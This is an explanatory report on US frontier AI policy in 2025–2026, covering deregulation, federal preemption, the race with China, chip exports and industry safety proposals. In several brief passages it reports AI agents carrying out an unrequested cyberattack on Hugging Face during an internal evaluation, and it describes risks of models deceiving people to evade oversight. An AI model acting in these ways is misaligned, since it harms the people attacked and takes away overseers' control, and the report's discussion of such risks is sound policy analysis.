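# Government positions on frontier AI: deregulation, market competition, federal preemption and the safety alternatives

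## What is the dispute about, and who has a say in it?

Frontier AI policy in the United States concerns what the law should require of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump and his appointees have argued that the law should require little of these companies, and that the federal government should set the rules rather than fifty state legislatures. State officials, members of Congress from both parties and some of the AI companies want binding safety rules instead. How strict the rules should be and which government should write them are separate questions, since Congress could replace state laws with either strict or loose national rules. In practice the two have become hard to separate, because several states have passed safety laws and Congress has not.

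### Frontier models and the harms people fear

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a frontier model of 2023 would be unremarkable now. Lawmakers therefore need a test that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do. They usually use computing power, counted as the number of arithmetic operations in training. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which the order called for owners to report a cluster, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full speed to reach the higher threshold. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, since a company that trains more efficiently can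 build an equally capable model below the threshold. Lawmakers often add a revenue test, commonly $500 million a year, so that the strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers" and not to small firms.

Biden's order also lists what the safety side fears. It covered models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control or oversight through deception. A model counted even if its developer had fitted safeguards against such uses, presumably because safeguards can fail.

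Of these, the cyber risk is the least hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos model proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks in spring 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. By November, banks, airlines and federal agencies had suffered outages. The immediate cause was the patching of flaws that AI had found, not attacks. Loss of control is much harder to weigh. *United States*, Tam's survey of the new rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie, treats the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks as uncertain, and much of the dispute is about what a government should do during that uncertainty.

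### From no specific rules to licensing

A government can write no rules specific to frontier models and leave their makers subject to existing law on fraud, consumer protection and product liability (a maker's duty to pay for harm from a defective product). A stricter option is to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and to report critical incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside body to check each year, from 2028, whether developers comply. The most demanding option is pre-release approval, or licensing, under which a company may not release a model until a government or licensed body permits it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for new drugs, and David Sacks, Trump's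 first AI adviser, attacked the idea in June 2026 as an "FDA for AI", as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The policies along this scale differ in who has to be convinced, and when. A disclosure law lets a company with a poor safety plan release its model, but the public can read the plan and complain. An auditor can establish that the company broke its plan, but a company that follows its plan may still have a weak one. Only an approval requirement makes a company wait for someone else's judgement before release, so only this approach lets a slow regulator hold up a harmless product. None of the state laws that Tam describes requires the licensing that officials warn against. Bipartisan bills in Congress would add pre-deployment evaluations and ways to suspend or shut down a dangerous system, but none has become law.

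Both sides also use the terms deregulation, federal preemption and regulatory capture. Deregulation means removing existing rules or declining to make new ones, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order. Federal preemption means federal law displaces state law. A federal "ceiling" bars stricter state rules, while a "floor" allows them, so a national incident-reporting law would end the Illinois audits if Congress wrote it as a ceiling, but not if it wrote it as a floor. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. An example would be a licensing test that the biggest developers helped to write and that start-ups could not afford to take.

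An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it, as Meta did with its Llama models. Officials usually call these models "open source", as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did in September 2026 when he told Congress that the country needs more of them to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Open-weight models complicate every option above because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model.

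### What a president can do by order

Much of the administration's AI policy has taken the form of executive orders. An executive order is a written instruction from the president that tells executive branch agencies how to use powers and money Congress has already given them. The president cannot use one to repeal a statute or create a crime, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order.

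A small and slightly comic case shows where the boundary runs. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". IBTimes UK traced the results in *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Agencies complied in their own documents, and the FDA explained that companies filing papers with it had no new obligations. The statutory definition of artificial intelligence stayed as it was. Then, in late November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term compulsory. Bloomberg reported that a binding requirement would probably take formal rulemaking. (An official who speaks of "SI" in late 2026 therefore means AI in general, and not some more advanced kind.)

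An agency binds private companies by making rules. It needs a statute that gives it the power, it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments, and a court can strike the rule down. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restriction on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips is one such rule. A statute is stronger than a rule. Congress passes it and the president signs it, or two thirds of each house override a veto. It then binds everyone, displaces state law if Congress intends it to, and lasts until Congress changes it. State laws bind companies that do business in the state, wherever they are headquartered, but under the Constitution these laws give way to valid federal law.

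This is why Trump has had to ask Congress for the ceiling he wants. In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get it. In the meantime, the order targets state laws with lawsuits and funding conditions.

### Biden's order and its replacement

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied to private companies through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company that was developing a model above the threshold or showed an intent to. According to the text in the Federal Register, companies had to describe their training plans and the security around them, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over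 the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own testing standards, those results had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

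The reporting section did not require companies to ask permission, and no test result, however alarming, blocked a release under it. On the scale above, it was disclosure to the government rather than to the public.

Trump has since described the order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". It is hard to see how a duty to file reports could do that, but the reports were a small part of an order that ran to 36 printed pages. Biden also asked officials to recommend ways of regulating the training, publication and use of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, and told agencies to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. It was reasonable to expect from the text that those instructions would lead to binding rules, though the order did not last long enough for that to happen.

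Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. That order cancelled a long list of Biden's orders at once, according to the U.S. Code's notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The better-known *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in the Federal Register, came three days later and already refers to Biden's order as "revoked", though many accounts credit it with the revocation, as Trump himself did in December 2025. It set a new policy, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also told agencies to find anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it "consistent with applicable law". Under that condition, an agency cannot simply drop a formal rule because the president has changed his mind. The new order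 did not replace the reporting duty in Biden's.

### Who holds which office

The people around Trump have changed a good deal since then, and some of the best-known speakers on AI have left the posts they held. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, or "AI czar", until March 2026. He was a special government employee, limited to 130 days' service, and The Daily Signal reported that he had used them up. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Reuters described as advisory, meaning that its members make recommendations but issue no rules. His co-chair is Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who was still director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in June 2026, when IANS published *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026).

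Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the new AI czar. On 4 October 2026 Trump put him at the head of a new Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the proper federal role. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) noted in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so its members have only the power of their other offices. Ferguson's power is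 considerable because the FTC enforces both consumer protection and competition law.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026). His department administers export controls on AI chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration recently renamed it CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence" to the name.

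Bessent leads on relations with China, including talks on AI. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule that Commerce issued, according to a Bloomberg story that Mint ran as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This suggests that some of Lutnick's influence has moved to Bessent. Trump's position is not fixed either. In late September he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, but in November, after they had met, he said that they both wanted regulations.

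Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff in November 2026, after serving as her deputy. The White House announced the change in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). It matters for AI because Trump had set up Clayton's force to report to himself and to Wiles. One of Miller's first tasks was to replace Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had carried out a June 2026 order meant to give the government more visibility into models before release. Kirsten Davies, from the Pentagon, takes over as National Cyber Director.

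Wiles left the same week Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, The New Arab reported in *Trump promotes Stephen Miller to chief of staff, replacing Susie Wiles*. Democrats take control in January 2027. After that, Trump can still veto bills, but he will need Democratic votes to pass any statute that displaces state AI laws.

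## Why do administration officials say frontier AI should be lightly regulated?

The administration's case for light regulation dates from the first weeks of Trump's term. On 11 February 2025, Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that he wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions, according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the focus of an earlier summit. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, quoted him as adding that this did not mean "all concerns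 about safety go out the window".

In July 2025 the White House released the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, it calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It tells agencies to look for rules to repeal and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. It also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, a concession most officials no longer make in their speeches. Much of the plan is about electricity, building permits, exports and the government's own use of AI rather than the regulation of models.

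On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for an AI slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. Two days later Trump replied on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). On 29 September, the day he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, he promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology bigger than the industrial revolution, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

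These statements combine three separate arguments. The first is that rules slow innovation and growth, which would be a reason to regulate lightly even if China had no AI industry. The second is that the United States is in a race with China and would lose it by slowing down. Someone could believe this and still think AI is very dangerous. The third is that people exaggerate the dangers, which, if true, would make the other two arguments mostly unnecessary.

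### Do safety rules slow innovation and growth?

There is a lot of growth to lose, a point Trump put as "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. According to the Stanford report, the Chinese figure probably leaves out a good deal of state-backed money. Investors also reacted to the September calls for a slowdown, with stocks slipping on the Monday morning after Amodei's essay, Newsday reported.

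Officials have not shown that safety rules for frontier models would kill the AI industry. Their most concrete complaint is about permits. In the action plan, the White House blamed environmental permitting and other regulations for making it "almost impossible" to build data centres, chip factories and power plants fast enough, and noted that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid. That may well be true, but Congress could fix the permit system and still require OpenAI to publish a safety plan. The plan also treats slow adoption by large organisations, rather than any shortage of models, as the main bottleneck. Among the causes it lists are a complex regulatory landscape, distrust of the technology, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If a hospital is holding back because it lacks standards, that is a reason to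 write some.

Research on regulation in general gives the officials modest support. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French firms, which face many extra labour rules once they reach 50 employees. Firms just below that threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate, and the economists estimated that the rules lowered innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent. The rules reduced incremental innovation but not radical innovation. The finding is hard to apply to frontier AI, because a company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to limit its growth to avoid filing an incident report. The French result makes it plausible that rules reduce innovation, but it doesn't show how large the effect of frontier AI rules would be.

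### The race with China, premise by premise

The race argument does most of the work in officials' speeches. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The United States and China are in a real race, and its outcome matters a great deal.
2. Regulation would delay American developers by a material amount.
3. A delay of that size would cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks the country accepts by leaving AI lightly regulated.

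The United States and China are clearly competing in AI. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all released or previewed strong models in 2026. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's better one. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, and he has also said that there is no "second place". His language implies that the competition is a race with a finish line, and nobody has said where that line is. The White House compared AI to the space race, but its plan defines winning as having the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning the chips, models and applications that the world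 uses. A country could have the best model and still lose that contest if its rival's models were cheaper. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its own model on top of a cheap Chinese open-weight one.

Whether regulation causes material delay depends on what it requires. The action plan contains no estimate of how far safety rules would set American developers back. Licensing could hold up a finished model, but the state safety laws do not require it, and a disclosure law takes up the time of lawyers and safety staff while engineers continue training. An official who uses the race argument against those laws should explain how they would cause delay. Companies also delay their own models. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and Altman said the next day that pacing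 "includes sometimes not training a model", CityNews reported. A rule that required only what a careful company already does would add little further delay.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

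Recent estimates mostly fall within that range but disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening, though The Decoder reported that an independent index showed it holding steady. In July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come out, and Sacks took its success as proof that the US could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index that month but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

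The lead can look much smaller when it is measured by test scores, though this depends on the test. Stanford's report called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% in the autumn on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, as reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). That comparison probably matters more than LiveBench for an argument about national security.

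The latest evidence suggests that America's lead over China is growing, and chips are a large part of the reason. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. As Washington closed off that route, Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies have also made their models harder to distil. Neither measure depended on American developers facing fewer safety rules. The article puts the gap at six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's comparison of two recent models, and suggests that it could reach nine.

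### A 60 to 90 day wait against a seven-month lead

Amodei has suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is a good test case because it is a real delay, unlike a duty to publish documents. If each wait set American developers back by its full length while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the average American lead of seven months would shrink to four months after one 90-day wait and to one month after a second. A third would put China two months ahead.

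| Lead at the start | Left after one 60-day wait | Left after one 90-day wait | 60-day waits that use up the lead | 90-day waits that use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (smallest since 2023) | 2 months | 1 month | 2 | 2 |
| 7 months (average since 2023) | 5 months | 4 months | 4 | 3 |
| 9 months (possible, late 2026) | 7 months | 6 months | 5 | 3 |

A single 90-day wait corresponds to a fairly small gain in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 3.5 points every 90 days. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, a gap Epoch AI compared to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

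So one wait would not end the United States' lead on any of these estimates, though a wait for every major model eventually might. But the table almost certainly overstates the loss per wait, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they would need 90 days to do what they could have done in 45, so a 90-day wait would set the company back 45 days. A wait of *W* days sets the company back *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many times faster the new model makes the work. If each wait lost 45 days, a seven-month lead would run out during the fifth. The loss would be smaller still if the company would have spent some of the wait on safety testing anyway.

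If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, as the US agencies allege, fewer American releases would slow them too. Beijing might also agree to some restraint. Chinese officials have warned about AI, and the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump explained at the time why he would go no further: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

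The officials' case is stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow, and a month's delay now could amount to several months later. American and Chinese developers both report that their models already speed up their own research. The index compares only released models, so it doesn't measure the gap between unreleased ones.

### Selling chips to the other side

Critics of the administration respond to the race argument by asking why it has approved sales of advanced AI chips to China. The action plan describes "denying our foreign adversaries access to" AI computing power as a matter of national security. Yet in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but far more powerful than the H20, the cut-down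 chip Nvidia had previously sold there. Members of both parties objected. It is odd to argue that the US lead is too important for American companies to wait 90 days while selling China the chips it is shortest of.

Administration officials argue that making China dependent on American technology is better than denying it access. Lutnick put this most plainly in July 2025, while defending sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. He told CNBC that China would get nothing close to Nvidia's best chips, but enough that its developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Sacks has argued similarly that export bans hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which can then use the revenue to catch up. The action plan makes the same argument about allies, warning that countries which cannot buy American technology will turn to rivals.

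The dependence argument has some support. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, which is what the officials said would happen if China could not rely on American chips. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg Intelligence figure, doubts that chip limits are holding China back much. But Zhipu's delays suggest that they are, and Lutnick's assurance fits the H200 much less well than it fitted the H20. The administration has also moved in both directions, since its November chip rule restricts access to the same kind of hardware. The dependence argument is a respectable one about trade, but anyone who makes it has accepted that the United States can give up a few months of its lead in return for something else, and advocates of safety rules are asking for the same kind of exchange.

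### Are the feared harms exaggerated?

The remaining premise is that losing the lead would be worse than the risks of light regulation. This is easy to accept if the risks are close to nothing, which is roughly what Trump and Sacks have said. MeriTalk reported that Trump called warnings about AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". Sacks said "this is becoming a panic" in a September 2026 interview with CBS News, published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

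The action plan, which Sacks signed, however, warns that the most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, two of the three dangers in Biden's order. It also concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Officials would enforce this requirement rather than rely on assurances of compliance. The plan does not strictly contradict Trump's "hoax" remark, which was about AI taking over the world, but the administration's considered position is not that frontier AI is safe.

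Events since the plan have made it harder to defend calling the risks "exaggerated". In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei, who heads an AI company, fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though nobody has shown that his forecast is right. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who have their own commercial interests, played down the danger of runaway AI. Officials can still fairly say that catastrophe is unproven, but not that the worry rests on speculation alone. Trump's explanation that people only complain about AI because America is winning concerns the critics' motives and doesn't address the attack on Hugging Face.

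The plan also contains the best argument that the lead outweighs the risks. The White House wrote that because American models are ahead, the dangers in them are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. A seven-month lead would then leave seven months to patch software and prepare defences. This is a serious safety argument for staying ahead, but it works only if someone tests the models and acts on the results. The lead also offers no protection when the dangerous model is American, as it was in July. Altman, whose company built that model, has since written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

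In his line about a strong and smart president, Trump defended control of AI companies at the president's discretion, without rules that a company could read in advance. In the same series of posts he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He would have had no reason to stop Anthropic if he thought the dangers were imaginary. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, described the result as "secret, arbitrary processes and vague threats of retaliation". Even people who trust Trump's judgement have to consider that the models will outlast his term, which ends in January 2029.

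## What do the safety-focused proposals ask for?

Proposals for stricter control of frontier AI range from a request for research to a permanent ban, and many come from people who build the technology. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each proposed a way to hold back dangerous models. OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among the companies, DeepMind's on an industry-funded regulator and Anthropic's on federal law. These leaders have a stake in their proposals, since their competitors would have to follow the same rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI altogether.

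### The employees' letter

The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. They did not specify the tools, but these would presumably include a way to check how much computing power a foreign rival is using for training.

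Employees of frontier AI labs published an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, but they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the aim in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment.

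The signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself, judging by the comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies worry about the speed of progress, but weak evidence for any particular rule.

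### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay called *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. By superintelligence they mean AI well beyond human ability, whereas the administration now officially uses the word for AI in general. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

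Altman and Brockman give an unusual reason for a limit. Much safety research aims at alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. On this view, better alignment research would justify raising the limit but not removing it.

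To measure capability they suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gave the *i*-th word a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea on 22 November and conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The second weakness is serious for a legal or quasi-legal limit because a company could keep its model's perplexity above the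 limit and still make the model much more capable by letting it reason for longer.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In a post accompanying their memo, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The memo does not yet oblige anyone to do anything. Diario TI reported that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. It also gives governments no specific role.

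### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an outside body should test frontier models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for US stockbrokers and is funded by them and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would fund the new body, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

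The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on benchmarks it updates regularly, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. This would cover developers efficient enough to stay under a computing-power threshold. But a company learns its model's scores only after at least some training, so the definition works better for pre-release tests than for rules about training. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*.

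At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The first stage resembles the White House's existing voluntary review, which also lasts up to 30 days. The White House has not published the entry criteria or procedure for that review. The second stage would be licensing by an industry-funded body rather than a government agency.

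Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. TechCentral noted that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. The body could perhaps stop a Chinese company from selling access in the United States, but that would do little about an open-weight model that Americans had already downloaded.

The proposal was well received at first. Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it, and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Within days Bessent was considering a version that would report to the SEC, and a news agency story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), confirmed that the administration was looking at an independent regulator. On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations published advice from three experts on the regulator's design,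 *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials went as far as circulating a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Then Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk spoke to Trump about their concerns and stalled the plan, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk's part is surprising, given what he had written in July. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in May, when Sacks called Trump at the last minute and persuaded him to scrap an order for extended government review of models. Bessent and Wiles later got Trump to sign a more limited order. Among officials, Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross pushed most often for more scrutiny, and only Bessent still holds the same job.

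CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept discussing a standards body of their own, with or without the administration (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that the companies had not agreed on what the standards should be. Without the government, such a body could not make Meta join.

### Amodei's route to legislation

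Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI models. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. Anthropic, which had mostly backed disclosure laws until then, published a framework under which a federal agency could block or withdraw such models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

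By September, Amodei had decided that testing finished models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could act together in ways nobody had asked for. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. The coordination among companies might need a limited exemption from competition law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce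 the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

The September essay was mostly a plan for companies and diplomats. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned that plan into an outline for legislation with five principles.

### The five principles

Amodei would first require a company to assess risks, covering alignment, monitoring and security, whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Requiring the assessment this early is an important change from Anthropic's June framework, which asked for a risk report at least every six months and so would have let a company train and use a new model between reports. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents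 publicly, but could limit sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.

The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. The testers would look at biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. They would also try to break the security around a model's weights, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its commercial release, its internal use, or the training itself. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure for this so that officials cannot make "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Givens made much the same complaint about current practice. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the science is too immature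 for officials to avoid contested judgement calls. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland still supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

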